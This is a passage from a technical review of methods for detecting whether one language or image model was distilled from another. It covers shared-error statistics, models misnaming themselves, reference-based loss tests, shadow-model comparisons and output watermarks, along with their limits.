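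Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models agree more with each other. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. The more accurate groups had higher scores on both test collections. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests.

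More recent work on models used as judges illustrates how much the choice of comparison group matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlated when they picked the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Between a leading model and an open-weight one, the average was only 0.07. An auditor who compared a leading suspect with its alleged teacher, and used open-weight models as the comparison group, would find a large excess of shared errors even if no distillation had occurred. The difference was smaller on a second dataset, and the experiment does not identify its cause.

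Being from the same family also mattered less than one might expect in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers gave true and false claims to 15 open-weight models from five families and used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them with one type of classifier, and 0.42 and 0.35 with another.

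Correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Part of the models' correlation must come from the events, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

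### Similar replies to open-ended questions

Agreement seems more suspicious when a question has no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that resembled those of real users. They used an embedding model to convert the replies into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while replies to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

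The wording sometimes matched too. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Their average similarity was 0.81, but DeepSeek-V3 was slightly closer to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family (0.82). Advertising copy is also full of such phrases, so neither the shared wording nor the similarity score confirms a suspicion that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but the possibilities they list include shared data and contamination with model-written text.

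Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that replies to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a rough length. They instead compared pairs of replies from 43 of the original models that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

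When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the replies used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect what people write. Nobody knows how similar human replies would be. The researchers tried to collect some through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of them and so did not use them as a baseline.

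Prompt wording also changes the results. When the prompt asked for a fresh or unexpected metaphor, the share of replies built on the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, counting only replies whose idea could be classified. An auditor who tries several prompts and reports the one with the most striking overlap could make almost any pair of chatbots look related. To avoid this, the auditor needs to fix the prompts in advance and give them to other models too.

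### Why these figures are not an innocent baseline

All these studies compare models whose full training history is unknown. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer to limit the influence of distillation, but this doesn't exclude distillation between companies. The average of 60% agreement on errors is therefore a fair description of the models on the market, but may be higher than the rate for models that never learned from one another. For the same reason, it is unclear why better models agree more often. They may converge on the same solutions, or their developers may use more text from other models.

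*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) shows how tangled these histories are. It presents ModSleuth, an AI system that searches technical reports, dataset descriptions and code for the models and datasets that went into a given model, then repeats the search for each of those. The researchers applied it to four well-documented releases (Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3). ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second check confirmed, in chains of up to eight steps.

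In a wider count that followed every known link back from the four models, 75% to 82% of each model's dependencies came from outside its own organisation. Only 28 of the 1,654 links were copied weights, while 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering it. Even the models' developers had not known about some of the links.

DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data. Its appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, a research tool whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An auditor who found traces of Claude in DR Tulu would be right that Claude had influenced it but wrong to infer that its developers had set out to copy Claude.

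SmolLM3's link to Meta's Llama is less direct. Llama rated the educational value of web pages, Hugging Face trained a classifier on those ratings, and the classifier selected pages for a mathematics dataset used to train SmolLM3. Llama's ratings therefore influenced the choice of training text, but Llama supplied none of it. Llama's licence forbids using its outputs to improve other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether that ban covers such ratings.

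Common tests also appear in training data. ModSleuth found GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in 25 evaluation roles and 43 training roles. Two unconnected models may therefore have been trained on the same problems.

Declared links are only a minimum, because ModSleuth relies on what developers publish, and developers of closed models publish little. Some developers may not know what their data contains. According to *Model Maps* (2026), Anthropic noticed that Claude 4 was repeating false statements that Claude 3 had invented, and concluded that it had accidentally collected Claude 3's text from the web. An invented falsehood is about the strongest evidence a shared mistake can provide, since no independent source would contain it. Even so, these falsehoods showed only that the text had reached the new model, and Anthropic needed its own data records to work out how.

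Models from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would make a cleaner comparison group, because the web then held far less chatbot text. But they are much weaker than today's models, and weaker models share fewer mistakes. An auditor will therefore struggle to find comparison models that are both probably not distilled and as capable as the suspect model.

### Tracing a teacher from style

Chatbots have recognisable habits of style. A classifier with enough sample text can tell replies by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek apart with about 97% accuracy. The similarity scores above can still be high because they mostly reflect what a reply is about, while the classifier can use small habits of wording and format. The important question for attribution is whether a student picks up these habits from its teacher.

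Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested this with students whose teacher they knew. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the outputs of one of five larger models (two Llama models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma2-9B). The tasks were summarising texts, answering questions and following instructions. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

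The obvious methods of identifying a student model's teacher failed. A classifier based on the similarity between the student's text and each candidate teacher's text scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one question-answering task, the wording of a student of the smaller Llama model was closer to that of the larger Llama and Mixtral than to its own teacher's. Choosing the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the student's text was also unreliable. Rawat and colleagues likewise found that methods based on string similarity often named the wrong teacher in controlled tests.

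Grammar worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues labelled each word with its part of speech and found the 50 most common four-word patterns, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a classifier to recognise the teachers by these patterns, then applied it to the students. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task. Short word sequences did slightly worse on most tasks, at 44% to 68%.

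These results show that a student can inherit sentence structure from its teacher, but the method is far from ready to support an accusation. The classifier always assigns a model to one of five candidate teachers, even if the model had no teacher. The students were tiny, and each learned a single task from a single teacher. A modern model goes through several stages of training on many sources, any of which could obscure the pattern. A developer could also have a third model paraphrase the teacher's text, which would probably change the grammar.

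### When a model gives another model's name

The most quoted evidence is a chatbot that identifies itself as another company's product, as when users reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called itself Claude. A language model has no record of who made it, so this answer can't be read as a confession. When asked its name, the model generates a likely reply based on its training and the text it has been given. Developers usually train a model on its correct name, but without enough of that training, it gives the answer that chatbots in its training data tend to give.

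Models commonly misidentify themselves, and distillation is often an implausible explanation. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that seven of 27 models did so. They also collected public examples, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which introduced itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4, which gave its name as GPT-3. They attribute the confusion to hallucination because the models' outputs differed too much for one to be a relabelled copy of another. That argument rules out a copy but not distillation, since a student model can differ from its teacher in most of what it writes.

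Models can learn wrong names for themselves from web text. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that early assistants said they were from OpenAI because ChatGPT was the only well-known chatbot in their data. As other chatbots became common online, the default name came to depend on context, so a conversation in Chinese might lead a model to call itself DeepSeek. The post also notes cases of Claude calling itself Qwen or DeepSeek.

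A second LessWrong post, *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, supports this with tests of base models, which have learned from general text but have not been trained as assistants. Every base model tested except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, mostly identified as GPT when it named a chatbot. The post also reports that fine-tuning on a teacher's text can pass on the teacher's name, more so with older GPT and Claude models than with GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5. It proposes that the student associates the teacher's style with a name it has already seen online. If that is right, a wrong name may reflect both distillation and web text, and a student of a newer model may be less likely to name its teacher.

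Researchers have also measured distillation in two separate ways: how often a model misidentifies itself and how similar its replies are to another model's. In one evaluation, most well-known models scored high, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, and base models scored higher than models further trained as assistants. A base model could score high because its developer deliberately trained it on a teacher's text, but web data containing such text would have the same effect. Because this innocent cause can raise both measures, agreement between them doesn't help much in identifying deliberate distillation.

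Prompts can also make a model give the wrong name. Many applications put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and these may include a name for the model to use. An earlier mention of Claude in the conversation can have a similar effect. Some applications also switch between models, so the reply may really come from Claude, and a screenshot can't rule out any of these explanations.

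A controlled test would use the suspect model's published weights or its developer's own service, with no system prompt and a new conversation each time. The auditor would ask for the model's name and maker hundreds of times, in several wordings and languages, and count every name it gives. An auditor who counted only "Claude" would not notice if "ChatGPT" or "Qwen" came up just as often.

The auditor would then ask the same questions of the suspect's base model, an earlier version and other models released around the same time. Suppose the suspect answers "Claude" in 60 of 1,000 trials. If its base model does so in 50, the later training has changed little, but if the base model does so in only two, something in the later training probably caused the increase. To find out what, the auditor could train three shadow models from the same base, one on Claude's replies with every name removed,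 one on another chatbot's replies and one on text written by people. If only the first began to call itself Claude, that would be fairly good evidence that Claude's text, rather than chatbot training in general, can produce the suspect's behaviour.

It would still not show who collected the text or whether the text came through a third model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes a further experiment that gives models different names and checks whether their behaviour changes with the name. This can separate a model that only uses the word "Claude" from one that has also learned to act like Claude, though a model could learn both from public transcripts.

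A model giving its own name correctly is only weak evidence that it wasn't distilled. A developer who distills in secret can easily find and delete the teacher's name in the training text, or train the model to give the right name. Asking a model its name is therefore most likely to catch careless developers, including some who never queried the teacher.

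## Testing a suspected teacher with token probabilities

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises the probability that a student model assigns to those answers, and usually to other text by the same teacher. An auditor who can see the suspect model's token probabilities can look for that increase. The auditor collects the alleged teacher's answers to a set of prompts, runs them through the suspect model and records the probability it assigns to each token.

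The usual summary is the average loss per token. For a model M, a prompt x and an answer y of L tokens,

loss_M(x, y) = −(1/L) · Σ log p_M(token | x and the earlier tokens of y)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A loss of 0 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about one half.

### Why a low loss is not enough

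Some text has a low loss under every competent model. A solution that restates the question, numbers its steps and ends with a stock phrase is easy to predict, whichever model wrote it. An auditor who ranks candidate teachers by the suspect model's loss on their outputs may therefore pick the candidate with the most predictable prose, even if another model was the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues tested this method by trying to identify which of four candidates had taught each of 19 students, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss identified the right teacher for two of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B. It failed for all 12 students of the other two teachers, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Guessing would usually get at least one of those 12 right, which suggests that the loss was systematically misleading.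 Adjusting for how well each text compresses, a rough measure of repetitiveness, corrected the results for Llama's students but still identified the right teacher for none of the other 12.

### Measuring the change from a reference model

Rawat's team got much better results by comparing the suspect with a reference model, an earlier or related model that presumably never learned from the teacher. The best choice is the suspect's own base model. For each of a candidate teacher's answers,

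score = loss_reference(x, y) − loss_suspect(x, y)

Text that is easy for every model has a low loss under both the suspect and the reference, so its easiness largely cancels out. The score is high only if the suspect predicts the text much better than the reference does. An invented example with three candidates shows the difference this comparison makes.

| Candidate teacher | Loss under the reference | Loss under the suspect | Score |
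|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The suspect's loss is lowest on A's text, so the simple method would point to A as the teacher. But the reference predicts A's text almost as well. The suspect improves most over the reference on B's text, where tokens are typically about 1.35 times as probable under the suspect as under the reference.

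The auditor averages each candidate's scores over about 200 prompts. These don't have to be the prompts the distiller used. The researchers took theirs from public collections of math problems.

One candidate will always come first, even if none of them taught the suspect. The auditor therefore calculates the margin δ, the gap between the two highest average scores, which is 0.20 in the example. The margin should be large if the true teacher is among the candidates and small if it isn't. The auditor reports distillation only if δ exceeds a threshold τ, which must be set beforehand using models whose training history is known.

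A significance test then checks whether the margin could have exceeded the threshold by luck. For each prompt, the auditor takes the difference between the scores of the two leading candidates. If these differences have standard deviation s over N prompts,

t = (δ − τ) / (s / √N)

With δ = 0.20, τ = 0.067, s = 0.4 and N = 200, t is about 4.7 and the p-value is far below 0.001. The auditor multiplies the p-value by the number of rival candidates, because picking the leader after seeing the scores makes a large margin more likely. If the differences are far from normally distributed, the auditor uses a rank-based test instead of the t-test. The whole procedure must succeed on two separate prompt sets and identify the same teacher both times.

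The test uses the threshold τ because almost any margin differs significantly from zero with 200 prompts, even for an undistilled model. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, so a tiny p-value shows that the margin would probably reappear with other prompts of the same kind. It doesn't measure how often undistilled models produce such a margin. If an undistilled model's style happens to suit one candidate, its outputs could favour that candidate on nearly every prompt and produce a tiny p-value. Only the threshold protects against this error, and its reliability depends on the models used to set it.

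### Results with known teachers

For the controlled experiment, the researchers used four small base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, three teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts. They trained a student for each combination, using about 1,000 of the teacher's answers, and kept the 19 of 24 students whose mathematics had improved. They then tested each student on the prompt set it had not seen, with its own base model as the reference. The method identified the right teacher for all 19. It also did so with programming prompts, although the students had learned only mathematics from their teachers.

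For one Qwen student, the true teacher ranked first after only 32 training examples, whichever of the three teachers it was. The researchers saved a copy of the student after every 16 examples and tested each one. The first copy was identical to the base model because training starts with a step size near zero.

This sensitivity helps an auditor find a trace of the teacher, but if a few dozen answers can put a teacher in first place, the auditor can't tell from a high rank whether the copying was a small experiment or an industrial campaign. However, the students were trained only on the teacher's answers and tested straight afterwards. A few dozen answers in a large mixed dataset would probably leave a much fainter trace.

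The method also worked on seven real models: the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and s1.1-32B, which other researchers trained on R1's answers. The ten candidate teachers included three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The method ranked R1 first for all seven models on both prompt sets, even though the auditors didn't know the training prompts or how the developers had filtered the answers.

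The method was less accurate when the teacher had been given unusual instructions. When the researchers told Llama to write its answers in a specialised format, the method identified the right teacher for only two of four students. This rose to three when they first showed each candidate a few of the student's answers so that it would imitate the format.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the test independently in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They used 12 public models that various groups had made by training R1's students further, mostly with reinforcement learning. On mathematics prompts, the method traced all 12 models to R1 when the references were the original base models, but only three when the reference was R1's student. In the second case, the tested model and its reference had both learned from R1, so subtracting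 one loss from the other removed most of the evidence.

Even with the right reference, the method performed poorly on everyday conversation prompts. It identified R1 as the teacher for none of the 12 models on one prompt set and for four on another. An auditor who uses ordinary chat to test a reasoning model suspected of distillation could easily miss its teacher.

A reference model can be unsuitable even if it wasn't distilled from the suspected teacher. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the student was a Llama model distilled from GPT-OSS-120B. The method was always right when the reference was either of two instruction-tuned Llama models, but always wrong when it was one of the corresponding base models. The student was instruction-tuned, so comparing it with a base model probably measured the effects of instruction tuning as well as those of distillation. Outsiders often can't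 get a closely matched earlier version of a commercial model, which its developer may never have released.

### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

The success with R1 depended on its visible reasoning traces. Identification fell from 100% to zero when only R1's final answers were scored. On one prompt set, R1's replies averaged 5,086 words with the reasoning and 284 without it, so hiding the traces removed about 94% of the text.

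Lack of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since random guessing among ten candidates would still be right 10% of the time. R1's students learned to reason at length before answering, so they may give little extra probability to a reply that goes straight to the solution, and more to another candidate's reasoning.

Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, writes no separate reasoning trace, but the method still identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students. Those students had learned from the same kind of text the auditor scored. This suggests the auditor needs the text the distiller collected, which may or may not include a trace.

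The right text to score is hard to establish for closed reasoning models. OpenAI supplies only summaries of o1's reasoning, so an outside auditor can't score the full traces. OpenAI could, but the full traces would be the wrong text to score if the distiller had trained on summaries. A low rank for a closed model is therefore weak evidence that it was not the teacher.

### Deciding whether any candidate is the teacher

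Deciding whether any of several candidates taught the suspect is harder than picking the best candidate. To test this harder decision, the researchers evaluated each controlled student on each of two prompt sets, once with the true teacher on the list and once with it removed. This produced 76 cases, and "distilled from one of these" was the correct verdict in half of them. The same procedure produced another 28 cases from the seven real models.

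| Models used to set the threshold | Models tested | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All controlled students | The same students | 65 of 76 (85.5%) |
| All controlled students | The seven real R1 students | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Controlled students, leaving out one base model | Students built on that base model | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| Controlled students, leaving out one teacher | Students of that teacher | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
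| Six of the real R1 students | The seventh | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |

The threshold set on controlled students did barely better than chance on the real ones. The last row is more encouraging, but all seven of those models have the same teacher. It shows that a threshold can work on new students of a familiar teacher, but an accusation may well involve a teacher for which the auditor has no known students.

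New teachers are a problem because the margin depends more on the teacher than on the student. Margins were large for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, and the full test detected all 12 of their students when the threshold came from students of the same teachers. Margins were small for Llama, and the test detected only one of its seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students also produces false positives for other models.

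When the researchers left each true teacher off the list in turn, the test named a wrong one for five of the 19 students, four of them students of GPT-OSS-120B. Jang and colleagues found more such errors with their own set of 19 mathematics students. The test detected 11 students when the teacher was present, and it made ten false calls for teachers left out of the calibration.

Every student in these false-positive tests had learned from some teacher, so an error meant blaming the wrong teacher, which is serious if a company is accused. The experiments did not measure the false positive rate for models without any teacher, which could be higher or lower.

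Jang's team proposes SCOUT, an alternative that needs only text from the suspect and the candidates. It counts short grammatical patterns, as the earlier tests on GPT-2 students did, and measures how far the suspect's patterns are from each candidate's. It then compares this distance with the distances between the candidates, so that a candidate's similarity to the suspect doesn't count as evidence if its grammar is similar to every model's.

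SCOUT traced all 12 descendants to R1 with both mathematics and conversation prompts. It detected 18 of the 19 controlled mathematics students and made no false calls when the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates. But it can't correct for an affinity specific to one suspect and one candidate, which shared ancestry might produce. Adding close relatives of the teacher to the list sharply reduced its accuracy, and later fine-tuning on another model's text could hide the original teacher. The researchers warn that a negative result does not show that a developer never used a teacher's outputs.

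### Unusual characters from o1

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 use many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues based a separate test on this. They copied each o1 answer and replaced every non-ASCII character with its code, so that a bullet point became "\u2022". They then measured how much worse the suspect predicted the coded version than the original, and did the same for the reference model. A larger difference for the suspect suggests that it has learned o1's use of these characters.

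Four students that the researchers had trained on o1's answers had gaps between 0.057 and 0.073. The controls were nine Llama and Gemma models that were unlikely to have learned from o1. Six of them had no significant positive gap, but the other three, all Gemma 3 models, had one. Two of those gaps were about 0.007, and the third was 0.037, about two-thirds of the smallest gap among the four students.

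The researchers conclude that the size of the gap matters more than its significance, and the two groups' gaps didn't overlap. But there were only nine controls, and one of them, a Gemma 2 model, had a gap of −0.073, as far from zero as the strongest o1 student's but in the opposite direction. Controls evidently vary a good deal, so a larger sample might include positive gaps of the same size. The test also used only 100 prompts from a single collection, and the researchers treat it as a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

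### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

The same team applied both tests to three models or model families whose training histories are not fully public. They call the results preliminary, and each case has a different weakness.

**QwQ-32B** is a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its preview version, released in November 2024, was a natural reference for the final version of March 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between the two, and R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate. Alibaba may therefore have trained the final version on R1's outputs. Some other change in training could have moved QwQ's reasoning towards R1's style, and the test has no comparison group for measuring how often this happens. Even if Alibaba did train on R1's outputs, this would not be unauthorized distillation, because DeepSeek allows others to distill R1.

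DeepSeek-R1 was harder to test because the reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, is a much smaller and older model. The QwQ preview and o1 both ranked near the top. R1 also had a character gap of 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap among the known o1 students. This fits the accusation that R1 learned partly from OpenAI's models. But a gap so far outside the controlled range is hard to interpret, and some of it may reflect differences in how R1 and the reference handle unusual characters.

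**GPT-OSS** is OpenAI's family of open-weight models and has no suitable earlier relative to use as a reference. The researchers tried GPT-2 XL, a far weaker model, mainly to show what happens without a proper reference. R1 and the preview of QwQ ranked highest for GPT-OSS-120B, while o1 ranked low. A common source is at least as plausible an explanation as OpenAI copying DeepSeek or Alibaba, because R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1, and o1's summarised reasoning puts it at a disadvantage in the ranking. OpenAI owns o1, so training GPT-OSS on o1's outputs would be ordinary in-house distillation. GPT-OSS also had large character gaps, between 0.32 and 0.83 depending on the model and the reference.

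The GPT-OSS case shows that the ranking can reverse the apparent direction of copying. A student's text may resemble its teacher's enough for a third model to favour either one. Release dates can rule out some directions, but companies use their models internally before release, and several of these models were released only months apart.

### Using the teacher's probabilities instead

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but the teacher's owner can always compute the teacher's. The auditor can therefore run the test in the opposite direction, by collecting answers from the suspect and measuring how probable they are under the teacher.

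Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed such a test for models that take both images and text. To control for easy questions, they gave the same prompts to four unrelated models and subtracted the teacher's average score for those models' answers from its score for the suspect's. They flag a suspect if the teacher consistently scores its answers higher than the others'. The control seems essential, because when Rawat and colleagues scored students' text under each candidate teacher without a comparison, they identified Llama's students but few or none of the other teachers' students.

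Huang's team tested 64 students with known teachers. A randomly chosen pair in which the suspect was distilled from the teacher scored higher than a randomly chosen innocent pair about 85% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent pairs, the test caught 33% of the distilled ones. A positive result at that threshold would multiply the odds of distillation by about 33, while a negative result would reduce them by only about a third.

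The detection rate fell to about 12% when the suspect ran with a different system prompt and to 10% when the researchers changed how it sampled its words. The owner of a commercial model controls both, so an audit may take place under much worse conditions than the main experiment. The test is cheap enough to repeat, though, at roughly 57 cents for 200 queries.

### Distilled image models

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that classify or generate images. It assumes that the auditor has the suspect's weights and can query the candidate teachers, but has none of the training data.

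For image classifiers, the auditor first needs pictures on which a student is likely to follow its teacher closely. The researchers trained a generator to produce pictures that the suspect classifies with confidence and that cause roughly the same average activity in its layers as its training images did. They then showed these pictures to the suspect and every candidate teacher and compared the probabilities each model assigned to each category. The candidate whose probabilities differ least from the suspect's is the likely teacher.

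With 100 generated pictures, this method identified the correct teacher out of four for 87% of the students trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On larger photographs from ImageNet, it identified the correct teacher out of three for 75% of the students. A version that compared the overall arrangement of the outputs raised these figures to 89% and 79%.

The teachers of image generators were easier to identify. The researchers tested ten public models distilled from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL or PixArt. They gave each student and candidate teacher an empty prompt and the same random starting noise, then measured how similar the two pictures looked. With a single picture they identified the teacher 89% of the time, and with 50 pictures they identified it every time. The empty prompt may work so well because many of these generators learn to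 handle one as part of normal training, and distillation often copies that behaviour.

In these results, the true teacher was always among the candidates to choose from. In a yes-or-no test on 30 pairs of student and candidate, accuracy was 86% with 50 pictures. The candidate was the true teacher in only ten of the pairs, so answering "no" every time would have scored 67%.

Shi and colleagues also examined how strongly a classifier has to rely on its teacher before the method works. A developer can train the student on a mixture of the correct labels and the teacher's outputs:

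training loss = (1 − λ) · (error on the correct labels) + λ · (difference from the teacher)

When λ was below 0.5, an independently trained model could be as close to the student as the teacher was, and the method failed. A weak influence from the teacher can't be distinguished from the similarities that all good classifiers share. A developer who uses a teacher for a small part of a large training programme might escape detection for the same reason.

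### Shadow models as a comparison group

None of the tests above includes a proper sample of what the suspect might have looked like without the teacher. Chen and Du tried to create one with the 50 independent shadow models mentioned earlier, which are copies of Llama-3.2-3B trained on reference answers. They trained another 50 copies on reasoning traces from the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on a random half of the same 500 questions, which in a real case would come from the teacher owner's logs. The two groups therefore share a base model, pool of questions and training procedure, but were trained on different responses.

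The auditor measures how much probability each shadow gives to the teacher's reasoning on a question. This produces 50 values for the distilled group and 50 for the independent group, and the auditor fits a normal curve to each. The suspect's own value on question i then gives a log-likelihood ratio:

λ(i) = log( height of the distilled curve / height of the independent curve )

λ is the natural log of the ratio of the two groups' normal curve heights at the suspect's value, distilled over independent. Suppose the average log-probability on one question is −0.50 in the distilled group and −0.60 in the independent group, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. A suspect with −0.53 has λ = (0.07² − 0.03²) / (2 · 0.10²) = 0.2. A score of −0.53 is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under distillation as under independent training, which is weak evidence of distillation.

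Adding the ratios over all 500 questions gives a total, Λ, in which many weak hints accumulate. An average of 0.2 per question would give 100. Read literally, this would mean astronomical odds, but the questions, like the shared mistakes discussed earlier, are not independent pieces of evidence. The auditor therefore compares Λ with the totals of the M independent shadows:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows with a total at least as high) / (M + 1)

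Each shadow's total comes from curves fitted to the other shadows, so that no shadow helps to set its own standard.

On single questions, the two groups overlapped heavily. A test that flagged 5% of the independent results caught less than 10% of the distilled ones. But when the test used the totals, it classified every suspect correctly. It also worked when the researchers used only the suspect's most probable next token at each point, which requires less access than full probabilities. A student from the teacher's own model family was even easier to recognise.

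With M shadows, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(M + 1), which is the 2% limit mentioned earlier for 50 shadows. A p-value of 0.001 requires 999 independent shadows. A modest budget is enough to fine-tune that many small models, but not that many copies of a frontier model.

Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakens this kind of evidence, although the test still worked in Chen and Du's small trial. The separation became clear again when the distilled shadow models had learned from similarly altered text. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their reference-based method would identify if one model wrote the text and another rewrote it.

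### Which innocent model to compare with

Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the independent shadows were easy to tell apart from the distilled ones. The independent shadows had learned only reference answers, while the distilled shadows had learned to write out a chain of reasoning. The test could be detecting whether a model has learned to reason in writing rather than whether it learned from this particular teacher.

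A real suspect is more likely to be a rival reasoning model. Its developer may have trained it with reinforcement learning, on solutions written by people, or, with permission, on the outputs of a different model. Any of these could lead the suspect to assign higher probability to step-by-step reasoning, including the teacher's. The suspect might easily score above all 50 independent shadows and receive the lowest possible p-value, even if it never learned from the teacher. Chen and Du did not test this case.

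A fairer test would need several groups of innocent shadows: one trained on other models' reasoning, one on human solutions and one by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The auditor could calculate a p-value against each group and rely on the highest. If the suspect scored higher than all the models trained on reference answers but only half of those trained on another company's reasoning, the accusation would have little support. This resembles the image classification control described earlier, in which each student had a counterpart with an unrelated teacher.

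The suspect must also resemble the shadows in other respects. Chen and Du trained their suspects with the same procedure as the shadows, which they list as a limitation. A commercial model may start from a different base model and go through several further stages of training. If any of these differences raises Λ, the p-value will exaggerate the evidence.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection more generally. An author who wants to prove that a company trained a model on a particular text needs to know the false positive rate, which is how often the company's training process would produce the same result without that text. To measure it, the author would have to repeat the training many times with the text left out. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford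 to repeat the training anyway.

Testing the finished model on other texts measures how that model varies between texts, not how models vary between training runs, so it doesn't solve the problem. The reference-based test has the same limitation, because its p-value reflects variation between prompts. Shadow models do show how models vary, but only for a training process that the auditor has invented.

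For distillation, the meaning of "without the teacher's outputs" is uncertain. A developer who had not used those outputs would probably have used other training data, and the expected score depends on which data. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a document can influence a model that never saw it, because other people may respond to the document or borrow from it. The same must be true of a popular chatbot's writing.

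This objection rules out an exact false positive rate for a commercial suspect, but a large margin over well-matched innocent models is still evidence. Its strength depends on how convincing the match is. Zhang and colleagues exempt randomly chosen canaries and watermarks from the objection, because the owner of the text creates the randomness before anyone trains on it. The false positive rate then follows from how the owner chose the signal, so no one has to reconstruct the developer's training.

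## Watermarks and canaries placed in a model's outputs

Every test described so far compares the suspect with models that the auditor presumes innocent, so its error rate is only as reliable as that comparison group. The teacher's owner can instead hide a randomly chosen mark in the teacher's answers before anyone collects them, then check whether the suspect has picked it up.

### Why convergence does not explain a random mark

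Two models trained separately can produce the same proof, metaphor or mistake because something in the world or in their data favours it. A string chosen at random has no such advantage over the alternatives. If an owner picks one of 1,000 strings uniformly at random and plants it in the teacher's answers, an innocent model, meaning one that wasn't trained on those answers, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that string above the other 999. This false positive rate holds whatever the innocent model's architecture, training data or ability, so the auditor doesn't need to find innocent models to estimate it.

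The null hypothesis also changes. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that the suspect model's outputs contain no information about the owner's secret key. Rejecting it shows that the suspect was trained on watermarked text, or on something derived from it, but doesn't show how that material got into the training data.

The guarantee depends on the owner's conduct. An owner who tried 1,000 keys on a suspect and reported only the best result could make almost any model look guilty. A court could reasonably ask for proof that the owner fixed the key before releasing any marked text, such as a cryptographic hash of the key deposited with a third party beforehand. The key must also stay secret, because a developer who had it could remove the mark and a rival who had it could forge the mark.

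### The green-list watermark

A watermark spreads the random choice over thousands of words instead of putting it in one string. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme for language models in 2023, and most later work builds on it or proposes an alternative.

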